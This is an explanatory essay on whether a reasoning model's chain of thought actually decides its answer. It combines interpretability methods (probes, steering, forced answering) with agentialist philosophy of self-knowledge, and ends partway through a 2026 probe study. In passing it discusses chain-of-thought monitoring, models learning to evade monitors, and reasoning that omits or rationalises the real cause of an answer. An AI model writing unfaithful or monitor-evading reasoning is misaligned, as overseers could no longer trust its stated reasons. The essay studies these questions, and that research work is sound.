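# Does a reasoning model's chain of thought settle its answer?

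## What happens between the question and a reasoning model's answer?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The chain of thought is ordinary text, and much of it reads like a person thinking aloud. Suppose a user asks such a model which gas contributes most to the Earth's natural greenhouse effect: (A) carbon dioxide, (B) water vapour, (C) methane or (D) ozone. The model writes four paragraphs of reasoning. It notes that methane absorbs more heat per molecule than carbon dioxide, but that the air holds very little methane, and that ozone is scarce too. It adds that people are increasing the amount of carbon dioxide, but that the question is about the natural effect. It writes that water vapour is abundant and absorbs over much of the infrared, then answers B.

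The paragraphs came before the answer and support B, but so would paragraphs written to defend an answer that was already in place. Whether they decided the answer depends on whether the model would have answered differently given the same question and different paragraphs. This matters a good deal to agentialists, philosophers who hold that we know our own beliefs and intentions through our rational agency over them and not by observing them. It is also a question about a mechanism that is fairly simple to describe.

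### How the model writes its text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it runs a forward pass, in which it turns every token so far into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each position's list using that list and the lists at earlier positions. The numbers computed during the pass are called activations. At the end of the stack, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the next pass begins. The model produces both the four paragraphs and the letter B this way. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained its model with a template that puts the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another, and the difference between the two is one of format.

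So when the model produces "B", it computes that token from both the question and the paragraphs. The architecture lets the question affect the answer directly, not only through the paragraphs.

A standard model computes its activations from the text to the left, so the same text would produce the same activations again. It keeps no hidden record apart from the text. But the activations at a word can hold far more information than the word expresses. While the model is writing about methane, its activations may already favour B. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied activations from a run with a written chain of thought into a run where the model answered the same arithmetic word problem directly. The copied activations could lead the model to the right answer even where the written chain had gone wrong.

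Writing out a chain of thought also lets the model do more computation. One forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. Each new token requires another pass, which can build on the tokens already written. A model that cannot multiply two long numbers in one pass may be able to do so by writing out the partial products.

### What training rewards

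DeepSeek-AI's first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, shows the basic training method in its simplest form. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The developers placed no constraint on what the reasoning said.

For each question the model wrote 16 outputs, and each output got a score relative to the others in its group:

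$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose also that all 16 outputs have the right format, so the format reward cancels out. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes outputs with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. Each score applies to the whole output, including the reasoning, so a paragraph in a correct output gets the same credit whether or not it helped the model reach the answer.

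Training still favours ways of writing that help the model get answers right, because outputs written that way are rewarded more often. During training, R1-Zero's average score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its responses grew longer. Useful text could also be an accurate report of how the model reached its answer, but the reward does nothing to encourage that accuracy.

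The developers of the released model, DeepSeek-R1, began its training with thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding thinking, which is one reason not to treat the tone of a chain of thought as evidence of anything. They also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language and applied a safety reward to both the reasoning and the final response. Neither reward checked whether the reasoning accurately reported how the model reached its answer. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines recommend that automated graders not see the step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade the people and programs that monitor it.

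### Two routes from the question to the answer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, drew the possible influences as a causal graph, in which an arrow means that changing one thing can change the next. Adapted to the present case, it looks like this:

```
question ------> chain of thought ------> answer
    |                                       ^
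    |                                       |
    +---------------------------------------+
```

The upper route runs through the written reasoning. The lower route runs through activations that the model computes from the question and uses for the answer, regardless of what the written reasoning contains. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) uses terms from mediation analysis, calling the effect through the text the indirect effect and the rest the direct effect.

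Researchers can separate the question's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought by changing either the question or the text and keeping the other fixed. They can change the greenhouse question to ask which gas has added most to warming since 1850, which makes A correct, but keep the original paragraphs of reasoning. If the model now answers A, the question has affected the answer directly. They can also keep the original question and insert the paragraphs that the model wrote for the changed one. If the answer moves from B to A, the effect came through the text. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) uses a finer graph with a node for each reasoning step, so the answer could depend entirely on the paragraph about water vapour and not at all on the one about ozone.

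The chain of thought may produce the answer. In that case, no answer is especially likely before the model starts writing, and the text leads it to B. Alternatively, the text may have no effect, and the model would have answered B whatever it wrote. The question and the text may also both contribute, as when the question alone makes B likely and the text makes it nearly certain.

The remaining possibility is that the text checks an answer the model already favours. This case needs more care because the graph has no node for an early favourite. When a bookkeeper adds up a column a second time, she usually gets the same sum, but the second sum still matters to the final figure because she would have corrected a mismatch. Similarly, a checking text would leave most answers unchanged and overturn a few. An experimenter who averaged over hundreds of questions would find a small effect and could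 easily conclude that the text doesn't affect the answer.

Bao and colleagues describe four structures of their own, which do not match the four possibilities neatly. In a "causal chain" only the text affects the answer, in a "common cause" only the instruction does, in a "full connection" both do, and in "isolation" neither does. They call the first reasoning and the second explaining, since in a common cause the text merely explains a belief that the model holds anyway. Their "instruction" is the wording around the question, such as the task description or an added remark about what the answer might be. They hold the question itself constant, so an answer in "isolation" can still depend on the question. For example, a model that recalls the fact about water vapour straight from the question, and ignores both the remark and its own paragraphs, would be classed as isolation. In the graph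 above, its answer would come entirely through the direct route.

How much a model can work out by the direct route, without writing a chain of thought, is changing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that base models which predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes one such change in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model: a later layer feeds information back to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers at least twice before it produces a token. The size of the change is debatable. Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI executive, has said that the depth of computation in the company's present models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even so,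 experiments on models from 2024 and 2025 may well understate what the direct route can do now.

On the upper route, the text could help merely by being long, since every token brings another forward pass. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues for separating three things that most experiments change together: what the text says, the path of the activations, and the amount of computation. He notes that on some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit of a chain of thought. If filler would have led the model to B just as well, then producing tokens mattered, but the points about methane and ozone did not decide the answer. Wang thinks researchers should study the path of the activations by default, though he calls this a working hypothesis. The text could still play a large role if he is right, because the model computes its later activations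 partly from what it has written.

### Reading a model and interfering with it

The simplest method is forced answering, in which the experimenter cuts off the chain of thought at some point and makes the model answer at once. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with four-option questions in *Reasoning Theater* and turned the model's scores for the four letters into probabilities. If the model gives B a probability of 0.95 after the first of four paragraphs, it did not need the other three to reach that probability. But it may not have settled on B before the interruption. The prompt for an answer sets off a few more forward passes, during which the model may work out B. The model also did not write that prompt, and might never have written it at that point, so its response may differ from what it would have done if left alone.

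Researchers can avoid the interruption by using a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from many runs, each labelled with the model's eventual answer, and tested on runs it has not seen. If the probe predicts B from the activations at the first paragraph, information about the coming answer was present there. If it fails, the information may still have been present in a form the probe could not detect. Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance, while probes that pooled activations over the whole text so far could predict the answer.

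Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run that ended in B than to a randomly chosen run that did not. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. If three runs ending in B score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three others score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, only one of the nine pairs is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC differs from accuracy, since a probe that guesses on four-option questions is right 25% of the time but still has an AUROC of 0.5.

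Even a perfect decoding score would not show that the model uses the decoded information to reach its answer. The activations may contain the fact that water vapour is the chief greenhouse gas without that fact having yet influenced the answer. Or the question may be so easy that anyone could predict the answer from its wording. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

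In a steering experiment, the experimenter might average the activations over runs that ended in C, subtract the average over runs that ended in B, and add a multiple of the difference while the model is working. If the verdict moves from B to C, and a random push of the same size does nothing, that direction in the activations has a causal effect on the answer. This result is stronger than any a probe can give, and Wang rightly gives interventions more weight than probes. But a large push can put a model into a state that it never enters by itself, in which case the experiment shows what can change the answer without showing what normally does.

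Other interventions aim at the text's share in particular. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) defines an index that compares two drops, one after an intervention at the positions of the chain of thought ($\Delta_{\text{cot}}$) and one after a control intervention ($\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$). Leaving aside some safeguards for small values, the index is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

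With drops of 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.5. "Bypass" is the paper's term for one minus the index, the part of the decision that does not run through the text. The term is slightly overstated, because the rule sets the index to zero when both drops are tiny, so a case in which neither intervention had a measurable effect counts as complete bypass.

### Two questions under the name of faithfulness

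Researchers usually discuss this in terms of faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what determined the answer. The term conflates two questions, whether the text caused the answer and whether it reports every cause of the answer.

A chain of thought can cause the answer without accurately reporting what led to it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the user adds "I think it's C" to the greenhouse question. The model then writes four paragraphs that make methane look stronger than it is, and answers C because of what it wrote. Those paragraphs caused the answer, but they never mention the user's remark, which was the most important cause. Now suppose the model writes "this is a textbook fact, and the answer is water vapour", but would have answered B without writing anything. The text accurately reports why the model chose B, but it had no effect on the choice.

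Even careful work can contain this confusion. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) extend the causal graph to reasoning models and hold that a model's output is faithful if its answer depends on its text and not directly on the instruction. To test for direct influence, they add a remark such as "I think the answer is C" while holding the chain of thought constant. This prevents the remark from affecting the answer by changing the chain of thought. A model could therefore pass the test every time and still be swayed by users' remarks that its reasoning never mentions.

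## What does agentialism require of a verdict?

Even a complete account of what caused a model's answer wouldn't settle which causes have to be at work for anyone to count as having made up her mind. Agentialists have been arguing about this question for human beings since the 1990s. Their own topic is how a person knows what she believes and intends, so it takes some work to find out what they require of a verdict.

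Suppose Ruth is going abroad for a month and wants to leave her house keys with her friend Daniel. She has to decide whether he is trustworthy. He once repaid a large loan early, and he has kept a secret of hers for years. Last spring he promised to pick her up from hospital and forgot.

### Two ways of finding out what you believe

Suppose Ruth asks herself whether she believes that Daniel is trustworthy. She could look for evidence about herself. She moves her wallet when he visits, tells him less than she used to, and feels uneasy when he offers to help, so she infers that she distrusts him. She may well be right, and anyone who had watched her closely could have drawn the same inference.

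She could also think about Daniel instead of herself. She goes over the loan, the secret and the hospital, concludes that he is trustworthy, and says "I believe he's trustworthy". Philosophers call it transparency when a person answers "do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true. Gertler's *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* uses the standard example, from Gareth Evans. When asked whether he believes there will be a third world war, Evans considers whether there will be one.

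Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that a person who knows her belief only by the first method is estranged from it, even if the method gives the right answer. To believe that Daniel is untrustworthy is to take it that he *is* untrustworthy, so Ruth's belief should depend on facts about Daniel. But her evidence is about herself. Moving her wallet is a good sign that she distrusts him and hardly any sign that he steals. She can therefore be certain that she has the belief while having no opinion on whether it is true. She would have to say "I believe he's untrustworthy, but I couldn't tell you whether he is", which is how people talk about someone else's beliefs. Better evidence of the same kind wouldn't help. In a passage that Gertler quotes, Moran denies that any degree of privacy or reliability in our access to our own minds would amount to ordinary self-knowledge.

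Agentialists accept that Ruth can learn something true by watching herself. They also accept that some beliefs and intentions don't respond to reasons, and that a person may have no other way of knowing about those. They object to empiricism, the view that self-knowledge rests on evidence or on some reliable means of detection, because they think it treats every belief as if it were unresponsive to reasons.

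The second method has its own difficulty. Ruth has been thinking about Daniel, so it is unclear why she should learn anything about her own beliefs. She learns what she believes only if her conclusion about him fixes her belief. If it didn't, she would conclude that he is trustworthy and then have to find out whether she believes it. Her conclusion would be one more clue to her state of mind, like the wallet. "I believe he's trustworthy" would be a prediction about herself, and if it turned out false, she would need some technique for bringing her belief into line with her conclusion. She would lose the authority she seemed to have as the person deciding. Moran holds that for someone who is really deliberating, "there is no further thing he does to make that conclusion his actual belief".

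People sometimes try to predict what they will do when it is theirs to decide. Moran discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has concluded that he should quit and then studies his own record to predict whether he will. The prediction may be sensible, but in making it he treats his resolution as an open question, and he can't do that while also treating it as his to settle.

In a 2003 reply to critics, Moran argues that a rational agent has a right to assume that her conclusions fix her beliefs, because deliberating would make no sense otherwise. That right entitles her to use transparency. He does not claim to prove the assumption, though. It may still be false of Ruth on a particular afternoon, even if she can't deliberate without it, and whether it is false is a question about causes.

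On Gertler's formulation of agentialism, what makes a person's view of her own attitudes knowledge, in the central cases, is an entitlement she has as a rational agent, and no amount of evidence or reliability can replace it. Agentialists and empiricists therefore disagree about what self-knowledge rests on, not about whether to use transparency as a method. Some empiricists, including Alex Byrne and Jordi Fernández, also recommend transparency, on the ground that it is reliable.

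### What a believer commits herself to

The estrangement argument relies on the idea that believing something commits a person to its truth. Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, explains this commitment by the questions a believer has to answer. If Ruth believes that Daniel is trustworthy, anyone may ask her why, and she has to answer with reasons that bear on whether he is trustworthy. "He would be hurt if I didn't" might be a reason to give him the keys, or to try to get herself to believe he is trustworthy, but it doesn't bear on whether he is. Elsewhere, Hieronymi describes such attitudes as embodying a person's answer to a question. If Ruth's answer changes, her belief has already changed, without any further step on her part.

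Hieronymi contrasts this with making yourself believe something. A person who wants to believe that the lights are on in her office can go and switch them on or, in science fiction, take a pill. Jonathan Bennett imagined a community, the Credamites, whose members can now and then simply decide to have a belief and at once forget that they did. Hieronymi thinks they do the same thing as the person with the pill, only without the pill. They act on their own minds, and a belief results. This isn't a full version of a control over belief that the rest of us exercise clumsily, though it might seem to be. So a belief can follow instantly from something a person did without being her answer to anything.

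The difference also shows when one person causes another's attitude. Gertler, in *Agency and self-knowledge*, describes a woman who talks her brother into planning to cook dinner because she wants him to buy the groceries. She has a good reason for causing his intention, but that reason doesn't justify the intention. Similarly, Daniel's mother might persuade Ruth to trust him because Ruth's trust would be good for his confidence. Ruth couldn't defend her trust by giving his mother's reason.

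When Ruth tells a neighbour "I believe Daniel is trustworthy", she does more than describe herself, because the neighbour can ask for her grounds and blame her if she had none. Agentialists call such a statement an avowal. Ruth's sister might know what Ruth believes, perhaps better than Ruth does, but she can't avow it for her. Gertler points out that knowledge of a mind comes in degrees, whereas the authority to take responsibility for an attitude is all or nothing. Annalisa Coliva goes further and compares avowals to promises. On her view, a rational person who judges "I believe that p" thereby commits herself to p, which makes the judgment true.

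In *Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2006), Akeel Bilgrami argues from commitment that self-knowledge is guaranteed. First, if Ruth hands over the keys freely, she is responsible for doing so, and he thinks nobody is responsible for an action without understanding the attitudes that led to it. Second, he holds that having a commitment involves being disposed to live up to it and to criticise oneself for failing, which requires being aware of it. He concludes that we cannot "have commitments without believing that we have them". But Ruth has been moving her wallet for months without noticing. If that is distrust, she didn't know she had it. Bilgrami could deny that this distrust is a commitment in his sense. Gertler objects that his thesis would then mostly cover conscious attitudes that a person would readily endorse, and few people doubt that we know about those.

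Philip Pettit, in *Making Up Your Mind* (2016), gives a more down-to-earth explanation of why saying something should settle what a person believes. People could not use language to tell each other what they think unless they generally came to believe what they carefully assent to. So Ruth, having weighed the evidence and assented to "Daniel is trustworthy", can normally count on believing it. She makes up her mind by deciding what to say. The same link between words and belief lets her make a strong commitment to others, because by avowing the belief she gives up the excuse that she misread her own mind. The link holds only other things being equal, and a speaker who lacked it would not settle what she believes by assenting carefully.

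### Burge's argument, and whether an empiricist can answer it

Tyler Burge argued for agentialism in 1996 from what he calls critical reasoning, which means assessing one's reasons as reasons. In Gertler's reconstruction, lightly shortened, it goes:

1. Rational agents have an obligation to satisfy certain norms, such as fitting their beliefs to their evidence.
2. Satisfying some of these norms takes critical reasoning about one's own attitudes.
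3. Nobody can reason critically about her attitudes unless she can know them non-empirically.
4. So rational agents can meet their obligations only if they can know their attitudes non-empirically.
5. If someone has an obligation to do something, she can do it.
6. So rational agents can know their attitudes non-empirically.

The third premise is the most important one in the argument. Without the word "non-empirically", the conclusion would be only that rational beings can know their own minds, which an empiricist can accept. David Armstrong, a firm empiricist, thought that purposive thinking required the brain to scan itself.

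Burge defends the premise by considering a person who knows his belief only by observation. A juror knows that he believes the defendant is guilty. He comes to see that the evidence is very weak, but he still believes it. He now has to ask how to make his reasons effective, and Burge says that this "is not critical reasoning". Ruth might be in the same position. She discovers that her distrust rests entirely on the hospital episode, and that Daniel had been in an accident that day. In critical reasoning, her distrust would end. If it persists, and she has to weaken it by reminding herself of the loan every evening, she is treating it as she might treat a physical ailment.

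Gertler accepts the contrast but denies that it has anything to do with self-knowledge. She imagines two jurors who learn in the same empirical way that they believe the defendant is guilty, say by picturing him and noticing that the picture has a guilty feel. Both then realise that the evidence is weak. One juror immediately stops believing it. The other can get rid of the belief only by repeatedly imagining the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime. The jurors differ in how their reasons affect their belief, even though they knew about it in the same way.

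Gertler explains the difference by defining the *agential position*. A person occupies this position on doing something, relative to certain reasons, if she can do it directly on the basis of those reasons. Gertler's best example is a Marine who lost an arm and is learning to use a prosthetic one, which bends when he thinks about contracting a muscle he no longer has. When an officer enters, the Marine has a reason to salute, but he first has to turn his attention to the muscle. Before the injury, he would simply have saluted. The detached juror is like the Marine with the new arm. Gertler adds that directness isn't enough for critical reasoning, because a person might train herself to believe whatever comforts her until it became second nature. Her beliefs would then respond directly to the wrong sort of reason.

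Sorgiovanni (2019), in *The Agential Point of View*, thinks this misses what Burge was asking for. Burge wanted more than reasons that work quickly. He wanted a guarantee that if Ruth reviews her belief and reasonably concludes that she should drop it, dropping it is reasonable given what she actually believes. Suppose she knows her mind only by observation, and observation leads her to think, reasonably but wrongly, that she trusts Daniel only because he flatters her. She concludes that she should stop trusting him. But her trust actually rests on the loan and the secret, which give her good reason to keep trusting him. Observation always leaves room for such mistakes, as it does when Ruth reasons about her sister's beliefs, so it can't provide that guarantee.

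Sorgiovanni is right that Gertler's directness is weaker than Burge's requirement. But he grants that some empiricist theories may not allow for reasonable mistakes of this kind, and that Burge seems at times to assume the requirement without arguing for it. The juror example alone doesn't establish the requirement. It does show, as both sides accept, that when a person reasons critically, her reasons change her belief without her having to manage the change. Someone who rejects agentialism about self-knowledge can still require this of a verdict.

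The disagreement affects how much an experiment could prove. Gertler holds that a causal relation can itself be a rational one. If realising that the evidence is weak directly causes Ruth to drop her belief, that is enough for her to count as moved by the reason. On this view, an experimenter who traced the right causes would have shown that the reason moved Ruth. Burge thinks that a merely causal relation between reviewing a belief and changing it is too "brute" to count as critical reasoning, so for him the experimenter would have shown only part of what critical reasoning requires.

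### Must deliberation have produced the belief?

So far Ruth has thought about Daniel and reached a conclusion, but most trust forms without such deliberation. She may have come to trust him over ten years without ever asking herself whether she should. Agentialist writings suggest two views of whether such a belief is her own doing. The names used for them here are this reference's own. On the *process reading*, a verdict is the agent's own only if an episode of deliberation produced it. On the *standing reading*, it is her own if she holds it for reasons and would revise it for reasons, whenever and however she formed it.

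Some of Moran's wording favours the process reading. He describes what he believes about something as "made true by, my reflection on X itself", which sounds like an event with a result. Pettit's careful assent is also something a person does at a particular time. In *How to make up your mind*, Ziff gives an account of beliefs we commit ourselves to through conscious reasoning, and describes such reasoning as a voluntary activity with an involuntary conclusion. Ruth, for example, chooses to go over the evidence without choosing what she comes to believe.

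Burge's argument fits the standing reading better. His critical reasoner reviews beliefs she already has, and he requires that they respond to the review. The argument doesn't depend on how she came by them. Hieronymi's view also fits the standing reading better, since she holds that Ruth has to answer for her trust for as long as she trusts. Hieronymi says she deliberately resists describing believing as a state in contrast to an activity. Moran is hard to place, because he also writes that "my awareness of my belief is awareness of my commitment to its truth", and a commitment can last for years.

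Matthew Boyle is the clearest opponent of the process reading. In *‘Making up Your Mind’ and the Activity of Reason* (2011), he attacks what he calls the Process Theory, the view that we determine our own beliefs only on particular occasions, by deliberating and then making a judgment that changes what we believe. He thinks its account of judging, and of how judging relates to belief, is unacceptable. Ruth's case suggests a problem with it. Say she judged in March that Daniel was trustworthy. If her agency was all in the judging, then by June her trust is left over from an earlier act, and she relates to it much as she does to a letter she posted. Yet if someone asks her in June why she trusts him, she talks about Daniel, not about her decision in March. Boyle himself holds that a rational creature's beliefs are themselves "acts of reason". He wrote in 2009, in a passage quoted in *The Metaphysics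 of Responsible Believing*, that we treat people as "in some sense in charge of what they believe and why".

A person has beliefs even while asleep, so it is unclear how a belief can be an act. Boyle calls belief an "activity in stasis", which Koziolek, in *Belief as an Act of Reason*, finds hard to make sense of. Holding a glass of whisky is an activity in which nothing changes, and we can say that someone was holding a glass. But we don't say that Ruth was believing that Daniel is trustworthy while she fried an egg. Koziolek presents the problem as four claims that can't all be true: belief is a state; we are directly responsible for our beliefs; we could be so only if believing were an exercise of agency; and no state is an exercise of agency. Boyle denies that belief is a state. According to Koziolek, most philosophers instead deny that we are directly responsible for our beliefs, and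 Koziolek is inclined to agree with them. He keeps what he takes to be Boyle's real insight, that believing something is an exercise of a person's capacity to be moved by reasons, and says that a state can be the exercise of such a capacity.

Koziolek seems to have the stronger argument about states, but the standing reading doesn't depend on that argument. It requires Ruth's reasons to keep supporting her trust after she has stopped thinking about them, which Boyle and Koziolek both accept. The drawback of Koziolek's version is that it makes Ruth only indirectly responsible for her trust.

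In *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005), Nishi Shah and David Velleman raise a difficulty for anyone who uses transparency to find out what she already believes. "Do I believe that Daniel is trustworthy?" can mean "shall I believe it?" or "do I already believe it?" If Ruth is asking what she already believes, reasoning about the loan and the hospital could change the belief she is trying to discover. She may have distrusted Daniel for months, then come to trust him after thinking it over for ten minutes. She would then know her new belief but be wrong about the old one. Shah and Velleman recommend that she ask herself the question and see what she is inclined to answer, without any reasoning.

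An agentialist can reply that Ruth does know what she believes now, and that this is the belief she has to answer for. That's a fair reply if she wants to know where she stands, but it doesn't help her learn why she kept her distance from Daniel all winter. The title of Doyle's 2022 paper, *Knowing Your Mind by Making Up Your Mind Without Changing Your Mind*, describes what a full solution would have to deliver. Doyle suggests that a psychologically realistic account will need both active and passive elements. The worry is less damaging to the standing reading, on which deliberation can confirm a belief that was there all along. It also matters in practice, because forcing a reasoning model to answer early is close to what Shah and Velleman recommend, while letting it finish may produce a verdict that it did not favour before.

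### Three tests for a written deliberation

No instrument measures commitment. An experiment can measure what a verdict depends on, and both readings have consequences for that. Suppose Ruth does her thinking on paper. She writes two pages about Daniel and then decides about the keys. Three tests apply to what she wrote:

1. *Openness*: the question was open when she began to write.
2. *Dependence*: her verdict would have differed had the reasons come out differently.
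3. *Content*: it would have differed because of what the reasons said.

The question must actually be open when Ruth begins, not just seem open to her. She might feel undecided when her affection for Daniel has already settled it. The question can still be open if she leans one way. If she began with a 70% chance of trusting him, much was left for the two pages to settle. At 99%, very little was left, and there is no exact probability at which a question closes.

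Ruth's verdict passes the dependence test if she would have kept the keys had she written that the hospital episode was one of many. If she would have handed them over whatever she wrote, the pages had no effect on the verdict. But the verdict should change only if the altered reasons would change a sensible person's mind. If Ruth had remembered that Daniel was once late for lunch, she should still have given him the keys. The test also has a problem familiar from philosophical work on causation. Suppose Ruth's sister was waiting to talk her round if she decided against Daniel. The verdict would then have been the same either way, even though the pages did in fact produce it. Testing what effect the pages had therefore requires excluding the sister's influence.

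The content test is needed because a verdict can depend on writing for the wrong reason. Suppose Ruth writes the points for Daniel in one column and the points against him in another, and trusts him because the first column is longer. If his record had been worse, the second column would have been longer and she would have kept the keys, so her verdict passes the dependence test. But she would also have trusted him if the first column had been a long shopping list. To detect this, one could replace the reasons with an equal amount of irrelevant text, which should remove their effect if her verdict depends on their content, or reword them, which should preserve it.

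The content of Ruth's reasons must also bear on whether Daniel is trustworthy. If she writes "it would be so convenient to trust him" and that persuades her, the content of her writing made the difference, but she is reasoning like the wishful thinker Gertler describes.

The two readings need different tests:

| Test | Process reading | Standing reading |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Needed | Not needed |
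| Dependence | Needed: these pages produced the verdict | Needed: good contrary reasons would have overturned it |
| Content | Needed | Needed |

Suppose Ruth has trusted Daniel for ten years, writes her two pages, and still trusts him at the end. The question was never open, so on the process reading these pages did not make the verdict hers. An earlier deliberation might have, if there was one. On the standing reading, the pages were a check, like the bookkeeper's second sum. Her trust is her own provided that she holds it because of what he has done and would have given it up if she had found something serious against him while writing.

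The standing reading is still not the lenient option. Ruth may be able to give excellent reasons for her trust and yet be unwilling to give it up for any reason, in which case her verdict would fail on both readings. Because the standing reading is about what would have happened, confirming that her verdict meets it requires finding out what she would have done with a different two pages, however balanced the actual ones look.

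### Do real people meet this standard?

Quassim Cassam objects in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014) that accounts like Moran's describe an ideal creature, which he calls *homo philosophicus*, whose beliefs are as they rationally ought to be. Such a creature can find out what it believes by asking what the evidence supports. But people often believe things their evidence doesn't support, and keep believing them after they notice.

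Gertler gives an example in which the trouble is harder to see. Roy's daughter asks him for a loan to open a restaurant, and he thinks it over carefully. He knows that most restaurants close within a year, but because he loves her, he gives this less weight than he would if a stranger had asked. He overlooks her lack of business experience and overestimates how much her cooking will help. He concludes that the restaurant will probably succeed. If anyone asks what he believes, he can answer by considering the evidence as he sees it, so his belief is transparent. But his optimism came first and shaped how he sees the evidence. Psychologists have found many cases of people inventing reasons for what they did. Roy's mistake is subtler, because his reasons are real but he gives them the wrong weight.

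So transparency can't replace the three tests. Ruth might be in Roy's position with Daniel. If she is fond enough of him, she will mention the hospital in her two pages and explain it away, as she would have explained away a second and a third episode. Her belief would match her reasons perfectly because she had fitted the reasons to the belief.

An agentialist can answer Cassam that the account was only about the central cases, and that a standard isn't mistaken just because people fall short of it. Burge makes a similar point about the juror, whose stubborn belief isn't an example of critical reasoning. This reply defends the standard but weakens the claim to knowledge that agentialists base on it. If Roy's kind of deliberation is common, it is hard to see why Ruth should have a general right to assume that her conclusions come from her reasons. She would need evidence that they did in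 the case at hand, and the empiricist would then be right about what her self-knowledge is based on.

Victoria McGeer draws a different lesson from our failings. She argues that a person who takes responsibility for her beliefs will sometimes have to look at herself from outside, as she would at anyone else, to notice a bias. If Ruth knows that she is soft on Daniel, she might ask her sister to read the two pages, or ask herself what she would think of a stranger with the same record. Moran considers this outside view a kind of self-alienation. It need not be on the standing reading, since Ruth would be asking her sister in order to consider reasons that her fondness for Daniel makes her overlook.

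## Is the answer already fixed before the reasoning starts?

Researchers can check whether a question was still open for a language model more directly than anyone could for Ruth. They record the model's activations at the last token before the reasoning and test whether those activations predict the answer. If they do, the answer may have been settled before the model began to write, in which case it would fail the openness test.

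Two studies from 2026 made this check and then steered the models towards the opposite answer. Both found strong early signals, but a signal that predicts a decision doesn't always mean the model has already made it.

### Predicting the answer from the end of the prompt

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Such models are trained to follow requests but, unlike reasoning models, not to deliberate at length before answering. They answered yes/no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism (a man at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from a few facts, such as the order of three books on a shelf. Each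 prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

The colon is the last token before the reasoning. For each task, the researchers recorded the activations at the colon for 500 training questions and sorted them by the answer the model eventually gave. Write $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the activations on question $i$ at one layer, and $D_{\text{yes}}$ and $D_{\text{no}}$ for the two groups of questions. The probe is the difference between the group averages:

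$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{yes}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{yes}}} \mathbf{x}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{no}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{no}}} \mathbf{x}_i$$

A new question $j$ gets the score $s_j = \cos(\mathbf{x}_j, \mathbf{w})$, which is high when its activations point the same way as the step from the average "no" to the average "yes". The researchers shuffled which option was A and which was B, so a probe that merely detected a preference for a letter would have failed. On 500 test questions per task, the best layer gave these AUROCs:

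| Model | Anachronisms | Social judgements | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

Picking the best layer by its test score slightly inflates the probes' scores, but not enough to matter for values near 1. Logical deduction is also the task where a chain of thought helped most. Gemma 2 9B got 65.4% of those questions right without one and 89.6% with one, while its accuracy on anachronisms rose only from 87.4% to 87.8%. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the logical deduction answers while writing the chain of thought, and the other answers before they start writing.

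A small calculation helps in reading the table. Suppose a model leans towards "yes" on half the questions and towards "no" on the other half, and each time ends up with the answer it leans towards with probability $p$. Take a probe that reads the leaning perfectly, and compare a run that ended in "yes" with one that ended in "no". With probability $p^2$ both runs followed their leaning, and the probe ranks them correctly. With probability $2p(1-p)$ only one did, so both questions had the same leaning and the probe ties, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore

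$$p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2p(1-p) = p$$

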